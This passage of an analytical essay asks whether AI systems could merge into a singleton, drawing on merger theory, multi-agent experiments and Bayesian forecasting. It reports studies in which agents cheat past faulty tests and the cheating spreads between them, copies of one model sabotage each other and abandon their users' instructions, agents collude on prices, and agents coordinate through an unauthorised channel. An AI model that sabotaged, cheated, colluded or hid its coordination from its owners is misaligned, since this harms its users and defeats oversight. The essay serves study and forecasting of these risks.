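Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) conclude in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* that the best models for different countries must diverge, much as animal populations do when a barrier separates them. They score a model by its capability, trustworthiness, affordability and compliance with local rules, and let each buyer weight these differently. In their example, a regulated European bank gives trustworthiness a weight of 0.35 and compliance 0.30, while a Silicon Valley start-up gives capability 0.45 and affordability 0.30.

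The weights are illustrative, not measured, and the conclusion is about which models suit which buyers. One developer could serve both buyers by fine-tuning the same base model, giving them different products with a shared lineage. The figures from Jiang and colleagues show little sign of a national divide. Answers from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had a similarity of 0.82 to those from its Chinese rival Qwen-Max and 0.81 to those from OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the models were answering everyday requests in English, and questions about Taiwan might separate them much more.

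*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides the clearest exception among frontier models. It measured how far ten models' responses strayed on 62 tasks. The correlation between Claude's and Gemini's deviations was only 0.12, compared with 0.90 among a group of other models. Claude and Gemini also strayed the least, which left fewer errors to compare, but the result still shows that two leading models can fail in different ways.

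Some other differences may disappear as models improve. Different models' answers were less alike than different people's in Basque, but more alike in the other twelve languages. Davey and colleagues also found, however, that a model repeats itself more in languages it handles better. In the judging study, the errors of frontier and open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, which could rise if open-weight models catch up. A forecaster who expects lasting variety should look for it among the most capable models, where incompetence can't be the cause.

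### Why likeness is not unity

Bostrom counts shared values as one route to a singleton, but he also suggests that a machine singleton might increase its internal diversity if that helped it reach its goals. A wide variety of models therefore doesn't prove that the world is multipolar.

Similarity between models doesn't prove that they act as one agent either. Suppose a landlord and a tenant use identical copies of one model to negotiate the rent. The copies have the same knowledge, manners and blind spots, but they are opponents as long as each works for its own user, because every extra $100 for one user costs the other $100.

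Similar models can still have some of the effects of a single authority. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants in its ranking. If the rankings had been random and independent, an applicant would have had a 0.3 percent chance (0.75²⁰) of being rejected by all twenty firms. With language models, about 20 percent of applicants were rejected by all twenty. Some of them may have been poor candidates, but for the others the twenty firms acted like a single employer. Even so, no one controlled that result, and any firm could have ended its part in it by changing models.

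Similarity between models may do more to help one agent conquer the others than to help them all agree. Many rivals are much harder to defeat than one only if attacks on them can fail independently. If the rivals all rely on nearly identical models, an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest.

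## Test whether separate agents act as one

Identical AI agents that negotiate for a landlord and a tenant would stop being opponents if they replaced their separate goals with a shared one. Wei Dai has argued since 2008 that AI systems may often have good reason to do this.

### Why merging could be cheap

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they lose deals because each side hides information. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to keep watching managers whose interests differ from theirs. Two AIs could also avoid this ongoing monitoring. They would build a third AI to pursue a compromise between their goals, check its design once while building it, and give it all their information and property.

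To make the compromise exact, suppose each AI has a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how much the AI wants it. The successor then maximises

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the two AIs agree on. With three options and equal weights, the values are:

| Option | Worth to AI 1 | Worth to AI 2 | Worth to the successor (w = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
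| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The successor chooses C, as it would for any w between 0.3 and 0.7. Both AIs gain by merging, because if they fought instead, with equal chances of getting their favourite option, each could expect only 5, even if the fighting itself caused no losses.

The AIs first have to agree on a common scale, though. If AI 1 multiplied its numbers by ten, equal weights would give A a value of 50 and C 38.5, and the successor would choose A. So each AI has a reason to inflate its numbers.

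Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton. Minds that can't build a joint successor could rewrite their goals into a common one, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. But Dai also saw that merging could stop once only two such groups remained, because no third party would be left to verify the change.

### When the AIs would refuse

Suppose AI 1 has an 80 percent chance of winning the fight. It can expect 8 from fighting, and AI 2 can expect 2. AI 1 would refuse a successor that chose C, and AI 2 would refuse one that chose A. Both would accept a coin toss between A and C, which is worth 8.5 to AI 1 and 3.5 to AI 2. But a successor that maximises a fixed weighted sum never has a reason to toss the coin. Even when w is exactly 0.7, it is only indifferent between A and C.

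Dai described this problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), two months after proposing mergers. In one example, an AI wants at least 60 percent of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60 percent turned into staples, and neither values anything less. A successor with a weighted average of their goals would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI would refuse to merge. The AIs could toss a coin first and build a successor with the winner's goal, but they would need a way to stop the loser from backing out.

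Different beliefs can have the same effect. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a safe whose contents each values at 3. Trying a combination means giving up something they value at 2. Each is 90 percent sure of a different combination, so each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from its own guess and wants to try it. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 percent chance, so it would expect only 1.35 from either and try neither. Dai concluded that AIs might still merge, but into something irrational under standard decision theory.

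A more basic objection is that current AI systems may have no explicit utility function to average. What they try to do depends on their training and instructions. They also can't hand over property that belongs to their owners. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai adds that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't. Developers who keep that power make mergers harder, and Dai worried that their systems would then lose to rivals that could merge freely.

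### Copies of one system

Dai's later essay *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* makes a related argument that doesn't rely on utility functions. Large companies save money by spreading fixed costs over more work. But coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees, because people have different interests and have to monitor one another. Companies therefore stop growing at some size. If all the workers were copies of one AI that shared the CEO's aims, most of those coordination costs would disappear.

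In a simple version of this argument, a company has fixed costs F and n workers, and coordination costs cn² in total. The cost per worker is

F / n + cn

which is lowest when n = √(F/c). With F = 1,000,000 and c = 1, the best size is 1,000 workers. If AI cut c to 0.0001, it would be 100,000. If c fell to zero, there would be no limit.

Dai suggests that some countries might put their whole economies under copies of one AI and outcompete the countries that didn't. That would greatly concentrate control, but it could still leave several rival national AIs.

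Copies of one model don't yet coordinate effortlessly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents built a computer game together. As the swarms grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the shared program, and the share fell steeply for two older models. Swarms of Claude Opus 4.8 and of Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because the agents stayed out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared their work widely and got it accepted. All the games were bad. In the model above, c seems to be falling but is well above zero.

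The merging route requires agents with different controllers to start acting together. If one company runs all 80 agents in a swarm, they have one controller from the start, so even perfect coordination among them wouldn't show that separate powers were merging. Measures of that company's computing capacity already include these agents.

### Tests from biology

Biologists have had to decide when a group of organisms becomes a new individual. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes a transition in which the parts lose much of their autonomy and come to share a reproductive fate. Partners that evolve separately need policing, sanctions or choice of partner to limit conflict. Natural selection then acts on the whole. The paper is about combinations of humans and AI, so applying these criteria to groups of AI agents extends the theory.

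| Test | In biology | What to look for in AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Have the parts lost independent reproduction? | Most body cells can't found a new body | Nobody copies or updates a member except as part of the group |
| Have they lost their own resources? | Cells depend on a shared blood supply | Members no longer have separate money, computing capacity or access keys |
| Have they lost their own goals? | Some cells die for the good of the body | Members abandon their owners' tasks when the group gains from it |
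| Does the group police conflict? | Immune systems destroy many cancer cells | Members detect and exclude defectors without an instruction from any owner |
| Does selection act on the whole? | Bodies compete and leave offspring | Buyers choose between whole groups, and successful groups produce similar new ones |

Rainey gives an example that fits the last row. Businesses compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and decision structures were stored in a portable AI system, people could copy the system into new settings, where it would recruit new staff. Competition could then favour the businesses best at producing descendants like themselves.

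A company's own swarm can pass the first two tests on the day it starts, because its agents never had their own money or reproduced independently. But a transition requires the parts to lose independence they once had, so this swarm hasn't undergone one. An observer should therefore record what each agent and its owner can do separately before the group forms. Failing the tests also doesn't rule out a singleton. One central AI that never reproduced could control the world, yet Rainey would place it largely outside the biological category.

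Anthropic's researchers also ran an experiment in which they told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, locked accounts and planted malicious code. Being copies of the same model didn't give them a common goal.

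The researchers ran 120 such conflicts for each model. Most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, while 98 percent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of the Mythos 5 conflicts, the agents held a contest over which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to showing agents keeping a commitment to one another against their users' wishes. It still looks more like a bargain than a merger, because the agent working in Rust looked for contest rules that seemed neutral but favoured Rust. All the agents were also copies of one company's model. The result would be stronger evidence if the agents came from rival developers and kept the bargain after their users objected.

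### Cheating that spreads without a common goal

Agents can also start behaving alike because they copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to get past the test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

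In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating, since an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

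Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds.

This is contagion, which doesn't require a common goal. A driver who sees others speeding may speed up too, without coordinating with them. Each of Vaid's agents could get its own work accepted by copying the cheat, whether or not the others succeeded, and none had to give anything up for the group. Seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" gave an agent a working method and a reason to think it was allowed.

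A warning from an honest agent worked well only if the system hadn't already accepted the cheat. When the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent cheated after a warning. But the cheating didn't reliably carry over to new tasks. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents that continued in the same conversation were more likely to cheat again, but a fresh agent with only its predecessor's notes showed little of this effect. If the agents had a lasting common goal, they should have carried it into the next task and looked for another way to pursue it.

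Contagion could still make many agents fail together, at least if they run on susceptible models. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. A mixture of models might therefore slow the spread if enough of them resist it.

### Collusion between rivals

Collusion is closer to joint action, because sellers who keep prices high all gain at their customers' expense. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four AI agents run competing firms for 200 rounds. The agents couldn't communicate, and Lee told each to maximise its own firm's profit. To measure collusion, Lee used

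collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means the firms earn what they would under ordinary competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a single owner of all four would.

When all four firms used the same model, the collusion score was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT's score showed no collusion, but only because its prices drifted above the monopoly level, which drove customers away. Overall, markets with a mix of models didn't differ significantly from single-model markets, although they should have been less collusive if collusion depended on the agents being alike. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Adding Gemini increased collusion and adding Claude reduced it.

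Likeness therefore can't explain all of the collusion, but the firms didn't act as one agent either. If one firm cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at the monopoly price of 2.05, its own profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls from 0.20 to 0.08. A single owner of all the firms would never make that cut, because total profit falls from 0.80 to 0.58. In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price while its rivals priced a few cents below it and took more of the profit.

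In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how other differences between agents affect prices. Two patient agents raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The increase was 10 percent when one agent sought only immediate profit and 7 percent when one had less data about its rival. Pairing a large model with a smaller one barely changed the increase, which was 21 percent.

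The number of sellers mattered more. Three agents raised prices by 36 percent, four by 11 percent and five by 3 percent. A single agent running five shops would have no reason to compete with itself, so the smaller increases with more sellers are good evidence that the agents still had separate interests.

Banning messages doesn't necessarily stop collusion. Anthropic's researchers found that agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, but agents without one still matched prices to the penny by watching public listings. Investigators therefore have to compare agents' actions as well as their messages. *Colosseum* (2026) compares both, using teams without a secret channel as a control. Giving two ordinary agents a secret channel changed both what they did and what they wrote.

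### Separating coordination from likeness

Two copies of a model will often choose the same thing without any coordination. If each independently picks option X with probability p, then

chance of matching = p² + (1 − p)²

chance of choosing differently = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.9, the copies match 82 percent of the time and differ 18 percent. They can't differ more than half the time unless something breaks the symmetry, such as a message or assigned roles. Tasks that need agents to do different things are therefore a better test than tasks that reward agreement.

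*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found this pattern in games between copies of one model. The copies did well when both gained from making the same choice and often failed when they had to choose differently. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents similarly gave their separate lines of work the same name.

Similarity can sometimes help rivals cooperate, however. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays. AI agents typically betray each other in this game, but *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling them how similar they are can lead them to cooperate. The reasoning is that if the other agent will decide as I do, it will cooperate if I do. Agents with different owners could cooperate this way without a contract, which would lower the coordination costs in Dai's argument.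 But similar agents can also fail together. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated version of the game in which they could talk, they all betrayed one another at the same time.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests groups of ten agents on a game that requires them to act differently from one another. Their guesses have to add up to a hidden number, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the number is 100. If all ten agents guess 8, the total is 80. If they all then guess 12, the total is 120, and the group can keep alternating between too low and too high indefinitely. If five agents stay at 8 while five move to 12, the total is 100 and the group succeeds.

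One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group's present state predicts its next state with how well the members predict it separately:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's total error, Xₖ is agent k's guess (adjusted for the target), and I is the information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. As a simpler example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the group's state stays the same in the next round. If the choices are random and the state is whether they differ, neither choice alone predicts the next state, but the two together predict it perfectly, so S = 1 − 0 = 1. If the agents always make the same choice and that choice is the state, each agent's choice predicts the next state perfectly. S is then 1 − 2 = −1, so mere copying lowers the score.

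Riedl also shuffled the agents' identities and shifted their histories in time to check whether the patterns depended on who did what and when. In 600 runs with GPT-4.1, groups settled into stable, goal-directed coordination only when Riedl gave the agents distinct personalities and told them to think about what the others might do. Even then, their success rate was not significantly higher.

The measure isn't yet reliable for judging a single group. On one version of the test, only about 3.5 percent of runs were individually significant at the usual 5 percent level, although the combined result was highly significant. Riedl also gave the agents their common goal, so the experiment measures how well they pursued it, not whether separate agents would develop a common goal on their own.

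Tests on real activity are even easier to get wrong. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small public wiki as an unauthorised message board. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) first tested whether different agents tended to edit the same pages at about the same time. The result looked highly significant, but the program had kept only pairs of edits by different agents, so all 2,286,667 pairs counted as coordination. After Murtuza corrected this, edits close together came from the same agent more often than chance would predict.

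The corrected test shows that timing is a poor measure of coordination when the agents' messages are available. The agents may not have worked alone, since 31.6 percent of the edits contained messages of the kind agents used to relay information.

The agents also appear to have come from one developer. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson discusses a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that directs others, made them more likely to defer to one another. If so, the incident is better evidence of how one company trains its agents than of whether rivals' agents would merge.

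### Strong evidence of one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes treating a group as one agent if we can predict its behaviour by assuming that its joint actions rationally serve a goal. But any behaviour fits some goal, because every action is rational for a group that is indifferent to all outcomes. The useful test is whether the same goal predicts how the group responds when circumstances change.

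Adding a fourth option, D, to Dai's problem would distinguish a merger from a bargain. Suppose D is worth 12 to AI 1 and 4 to AI 2, and each can expect 5 without a deal. Two bargainers could agree on C, which gives each 7, but AI 2 would refuse D unless AI 1 compensated it. A merged agent that weighted both AIs' values equally would choose D, because D averages 8 and C averages 7.

Researchers could try this with agents from rival developers whose owners have opposed interests. They would have to rule out later compensation, since two agents that were only bargaining could otherwise take turns losing. They would also have to vary which agent loses and run a control in which the agents have no contact. If isolated agents chose D just as often, shared values from training would be the more likely explanation, and that is a different route to a singleton.

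If agents kept choosing the best joint outcome in new tasks, no matter which of them lost out, and did so only after they had been in contact, that would be strong evidence that they act as one. The evidence would be even stronger if they kept doing this after their owners told them to stop, or if they moved money and computing capacity into accounts that no single owner could control.

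## Combine the signals into a probability

Nobody has yet observed rival companies' agents acting as one in this way, so forecasters have to combine weaker signals, which conflict. For example, a few developers are taking a growing share of the world's compute, but the company with the best model keeps changing. Bayes' theorem gives a rule for how far each signal should move a forecast.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

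The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 30 percent is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. A new observation changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observation if one forecast is true, divided by its chance if the rival forecast is true. The CIA analyst Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gives the example of a country that moves troops to a border. If the move is twice as likely when the country is about to attack as when it isn't, the ratio is 2 and the odds of an attack double.

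An observation that fits a forecast is weak evidence for it if the observation was likely anyway. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes an analyst who put the chance that Israel was planning to attack Syria at 10 percent. An Israeli minister then called the country's economic situation one of "war and scarcity". The analyst thought the minister was 99 percent likely to say this if Israel was planning an attack and 80 percent likely to say it if not. The ratio of these two likelihoods was only 1.24, so the probability that Israel was planning an attack rose only to 12 percent.

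Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes how the CIA tried the method during a crisis in 1969. Six analysts initially put the probability of a Soviet nuclear attack on China in September at between 20 and 85 percent. Each week they gave a new intuitive estimate and judged the week's events one by one, and a second estimate was calculated from those judgments using Bayes' theorem. For five of the six, the calculated estimate stayed below the intuitive one, and no attack came. This is weak evidence for the method, because any method that lowered the estimates would have looked good that month. The more convincing benefit was that the analysts could see why they disagreed. One considered the Soviet premier's visit to Beijing irrelevant, while another took it as a strong sign of peace.

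### Choosing a starting probability

The calculation needs a prior, the probability before the new evidence. Published forecasts can help, but they vary widely. The closest match to Bostrom's idea is *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), a question on Metaculus, where volunteers post forecasts. The researcher Jacob Pfau cites another Metaculus question that uses an economic definition. A play-money market, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, uses a third definition.

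| Forecast | Date | What counts as one agent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | A singleton instead of a multipolar world | 50% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | The same | 33% |
| Metaculus, cited by Pfau | Undated | One AI system produces over half of world output within five years of the first transformative AI | 45% |
| Play-money market | Undated, with comments from 2023 | One superintelligence outgrows every single government before a second appears | 64% |

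The market's definition is looser than Bostrom's, since an AI system could be stronger than any one government and still lose to several together. One person will also decide who wins the bets. The Metaculus forecast fell from 50 to 33 percent, which halved the odds, while the number of forecasters rose only from 54 to 59. With so few people, the drop may reflect who took part more than anything that happened in AI.

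Expert polls are even harder to use. Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton* drew on interviews with 32 AI researchers, apparently in 2019, judging by AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen*. Some 58 percent expected AI to stay fragmented, 21 percent expected it to unite, and 21 percent said neither or both. The poll is now old, and its percentages are consistent with only 24 people having answered, in which case one person changing their mind could have moved either 21 percent figure to 25 percent.

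Even a large poll of this kind shows only how many people gave each answer, not how likely they thought each outcome was. If the 21 percent each saw a 60 percent chance of unity and everyone else saw a 40 percent chance, the average estimate would be about 44 percent.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran a newer survey from April to June 2026. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report that 46 percent of respondents leaned towards two or three actors being able to build frontier AI in 2035, and 54 percent towards dozens. Few chose the middle of the scale. But two or three independent actors would still make a multipolar world, so the survey doesn't give a probability of a singleton. The split also depends on the respondents' ages, since 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, compared with 32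 percent of those 65 and older.

Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that in late 2025, the median expert on its panel expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. Experts who underestimate the speed of AI progress may be wrong about concentration too, though we can't tell from this in which direction.

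A forecaster who borrows one of these numbers has to adapt it. If there is a 33 percent chance of a singleton once transformative AI exists, and an 80 percent chance that such AI exists by 2050, the chance of a singleton arising that way by 2050 is 0.33 × 0.8, or 26 percent. The forecaster should also update only on what has changed since the borrowed forecast. People who forecast on Metaculus in November 2025 already knew that a few companies owned most AI chips, so raising their figure for that reason would count that fact twice.

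### Write down the thresholds first

A forecaster who has already seen the data can nearly always find a measure that supports the forecast they prefer. During 2025, the five leading developers' share of all AI chips rose, but concentration among the five hardly changed. A forecaster who chose between those measures afterwards could report either that concentration rose or that it hardly changed.

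Prediction markets avoid this by fixing the rules before trading starts. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), Kalshi offers contracts on which company will lead a particular coding benchmark at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. Later corrections to the benchmark don't count, and all nine contracts pay nothing if an unlisted company wins. These rules will settle who won, but forecasts still differed. In August, traders gave Anthropic nearly a 60 percent chance, while the median on a panel of eight experts was 35 percent.

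The choice of signals matters as much as the wording. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 AI experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters for questions whose answers would greatly change their view of AI risk. They collected 75 questions. CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, the questionnaire behind the 2026 survey, asks how much each of seven events would shift an expert's estimates if it happened within three years. More than 60 percent of respondents thought nationalising a leading AI lab would concentrate capabilities.

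A rare event can be more worth watching than a common one. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30 percent chance that a singleton is coming. She thinks a government will take over a leading lab by 2030 with a probability of 20 percent if a singleton is coming and 5 percent otherwise. A takeover would raise her forecast to 63 percent, and its absence would lower it to 27 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average 6.3 points. Now suppose she thinks the lag behind the leading model will rise with a probability of 60 percent if a singleton is coming and 50 percent otherwise. Learning whether it rose would move her forecast by 4.2 points on average.

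### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster starts with a 30 percent chance that a singleton will form by the end of 2050. She lists five signals, defines a threshold for each, and writes down how likely each result would be under the two forecasts. A year later, all five results have occurred.

| Result | Chance if a singleton is coming | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Forecast so far |
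|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute becomes more concentrated | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Revenue becomes more concentrated | 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 46% |
| Models become more alike | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 50% |
| The leading developer changes | 45% | 75% | 0.6 | 38% |
| The open-weight lag stays short | 56% | 80% | 0.7 | 30% |

The five ratios multiply to 0.98, so the forecast barely changes. Someone who started at 64 percent would still be at about 64. With evidence this balanced, nearly all the disagreement between two forecasters comes from their priors.

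Counting only the first three results would have given her 50 percent, and counting only the last two would have given her 15 percent. So she could have defended any forecast from "unlikely" to "even odds" without reporting a false number.

Multiplying all five ratios also assumes that the signals are independent under each forecast. Compute and revenue aren't, because revenue pays for chips and chips let a company serve more customers. For linked signals, the ratio of the second has to take the first into account:

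joint ratio = ratio for compute × ratio for revenue, given what compute did

If compute multiplies the odds by 1.5 and revenue then multiplies them by only 1.07, the two signals together multiply the odds by about 1.6 instead of 1.95. This correction lowers the forecast to 26 percent.

### How double counting grows

This four-point error grows with the number of linked items. If ten news stories about the same rise in revenue each multiplied the odds by 1.3, together they would multiply the odds by almost 14 and raise the forecast from 30 to 86 percent. The error usually shows up as near-certainty based on many weak items. The CIA's coordinators merged duplicates to avoid it. Fisk explains that when one analyst listed a Soviet diplomatic probe and another listed a contact between American and Soviet officials about the war, the common list included them as one event.

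Zlotnick describes a less obvious kind of dependence, in which a signal loses value because earlier signals have narrowed the rival hypothesis. Suppose a multipolar future could mean either a few giant powers or many dispersed ones, and the two start out equally likely. Each year, compute has a 90 percent chance of becoming more concentrated if the world is heading toward a singleton or a few giants, and a 30 percent chance if power is dispersing. The first yearly rise in concentration then favors a singleton by a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, where 0.6 is the average of the two multipolar cases.

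After that rise, however, a multipolar future most likely means a few giants, which would also keep growing, so the second rise multiplies the odds by only 1.2 and the third by 1.07. Counting all three rises at 1.5 would multiply the odds by 3.4 instead of the correct 1.9. Compute concentration can show that the world is moving away from dispersed power, but not whether it is heading toward one giant or three.

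### Readings that mislead

Selective counting often moves a forecast in the same direction at review after review. Before a result comes in, the possible later forecasts, weighted by their chances, have to average out to the present one. In the worked example, the compute signal has a 57.5 percent chance of raising the forecast to 39 percent and a 42.5 percent chance of lowering it to 18 percent, which averages out to the present 30 percent. Someone whose forecast rises at almost every review should check whether results that would have lowered it are missing.

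Some evidence may be missing because nobody reported it. News outlets report a merger, but not another year without one. Schweitzer's analysts accounted for this by adding an item for how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that *only* the listed events would occur.

Old data cause a different error. The estimates of developers' compute describe the end of 2025, so by late 2026 they leave out most of the chips in use. A forecaster can check how much this matters by removing all data more than a year old and recalculating. If the forecast changes a lot, the original relied on conditions that may no longer exist.

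Secret data are worse, because outsiders have to rely on leaks. Suppose a leading company has a 30 percent chance of having an unreleased model a year ahead of its rivals if a singleton is coming, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. Knowing that it had such a model would be worth a ratio of 3. But if journalists would report the lead 80 percent of the time when it exists and 20 percent of the time when it doesn't, the ratio for a news report is

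(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.38 / 0.26 ≈ 1.5

People also judge a source by whether they like its message. Zlotnick suggests that in 1962, analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never send missiles to Cuba had a reason to dismiss refugees who reported seeing them. A forecaster should therefore decide how reliable leaks are before reading the next one.

Companies can also influence some of the measures by training on a benchmark's public questions, timing a release to take first place for a week, or choosing the accounting method that makes revenue look larger. A gap between a measure the company can influence and one it can't is a sign of this. For example, open-weight models show longer lags on private tests than on public ones. Forecasters can cheat too. When their names appeared on the charts, some of Schweitzer's analysts adjusted their ratios to get the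 result they wanted. The CIA nearly ended the problem by giving them a separate chart for their hunches.

A signal that both forecasts predict should have a likelihood ratio close to 1, however impressive it looks. Asking people on both sides for their probabilities before the result is known can identify these signals. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* brought together two groups that had published opposed forecasts in 2025. One group expected superintelligence within a decade or so, and the other expected AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies. But the first group also expected progress to be continuous until AI systems automated AI research, so steady progress before that point can't show which group is right.

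Actions meant to change the outcome need separate treatment. In 1962, President Kennedy warned Moscow not to put missiles in Cuba. The warning was more likely if missiles were on their way, so a careless analyst would have raised the odds of missiles in Cuba, even though Kennedy hoped to lower them. A law to break up the largest AI company would pose the same problem. Zlotnick's remedy is to imagine that the odds were even before the action and estimate what they would be after it. Those new odds can serve as the likelihood ratio.

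### If the change would be sudden

Many people who expect a singleton expect it to emerge suddenly. They think several developers could stay close together until one automates AI research and leaves the others behind within months. In Emerj's old poll, nobody who expected AI to improve slowly thought it would unite into one agent, though the groups were tiny. If the change would be sudden, we should expect today's rivalry whether AI ends up as one agent or stays multipolar, so the rivalry is weak evidence for either outcome.

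A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let q be the share of the singleton forecast that consists of sudden routes, and suppose that on those routes the world looks just like a multipolar one until the change. If L is the combined ratio for the gradual routes, then

overall ratio = q + (1 − q)L

In the worked example, the changes of leader and the short open-weight lag have a combined ratio of 0.42, which would lower the forecast from 30 to 15 percent. With q at 0.5, the ratio weakens to 0.71 and the forecast falls only to 23 percent. If the evidence ruled out every gradual route, so that L was zero, the forecast would still be 18 percent with q at 0.5 and 28 percent with q at 0.9.

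The argument is valid, but it applies to evidence for a singleton as well as evidence against it. If q is 1, the overall ratio is 1 whatever L is, so neither rising compute concentration nor a change of leader should change the singleton forecast. A forecaster who dismisses plurality because they expect a sudden change, but cites every merger as a warning, is applying the argument selectively.

With q at 1 and no date, the forecast also becomes untestable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about a well-known book that predicts human extinction from AI. CIA analysts faced this problem too. Schweitzer restricts the method to events that produce early signs, and Zlotnick notes that "no change" is usually the right forecast, so a warning system can look accurate for years without ever having correctly predicted a change.

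Someone who expects a sudden change can still make a testable forecast by naming what would trigger it and how soon it would follow. For example, OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The forecaster could choose 95 percent as the trigger and predict that within three years of reaching it, every rival's best model will be at least a year behind. If several companies are still level after those three years, the forecaster has to lower q. If the forecaster then moves the trigger to 99 percent, that should count as a new forecast, and the original should count as failed.

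### Reviews and records

A review every three months would suit most of the signals. Companies report revenue quarterly, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* updated its company database in late November 2026. More frequent reviews would mostly pick up noise, since models stay on the OECD's frontier for only a few months. Some events justify an immediate review, such as a government takeover of a lab, a merger between leading developers, or credible evidence of a large lead in unreleased models.

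Once a year, the forecaster should also reconsider the prior, the ratios and the list of signals. Schweitzer's team asked about the next 30 days, so the period moved forward with every report. They dropped old evidence and recalculated from the starting probabilities, which they also revised occasionally. But with a fixed date such as 2050, each year without a singleton lowers the probability of one by that date. If the 30 percent risk were spread evenly over the 24 years from the end of 2026, 12 years without a singleton would reduce it to about 18 percent. Someone who expects a late, sudden change would lower the probability more slowly, and should write down the schedule for doing so now.

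AI tools can supply a cheap second estimate at each review. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one tool produced a long-range forecast of 7 percent in five minutes for $8. A competing tool gave 8.8 percent, and a human expert gave 5 to 10 percent. Language models tend to make the same forecasting errors, which makes agreement between such tools less reassuring.

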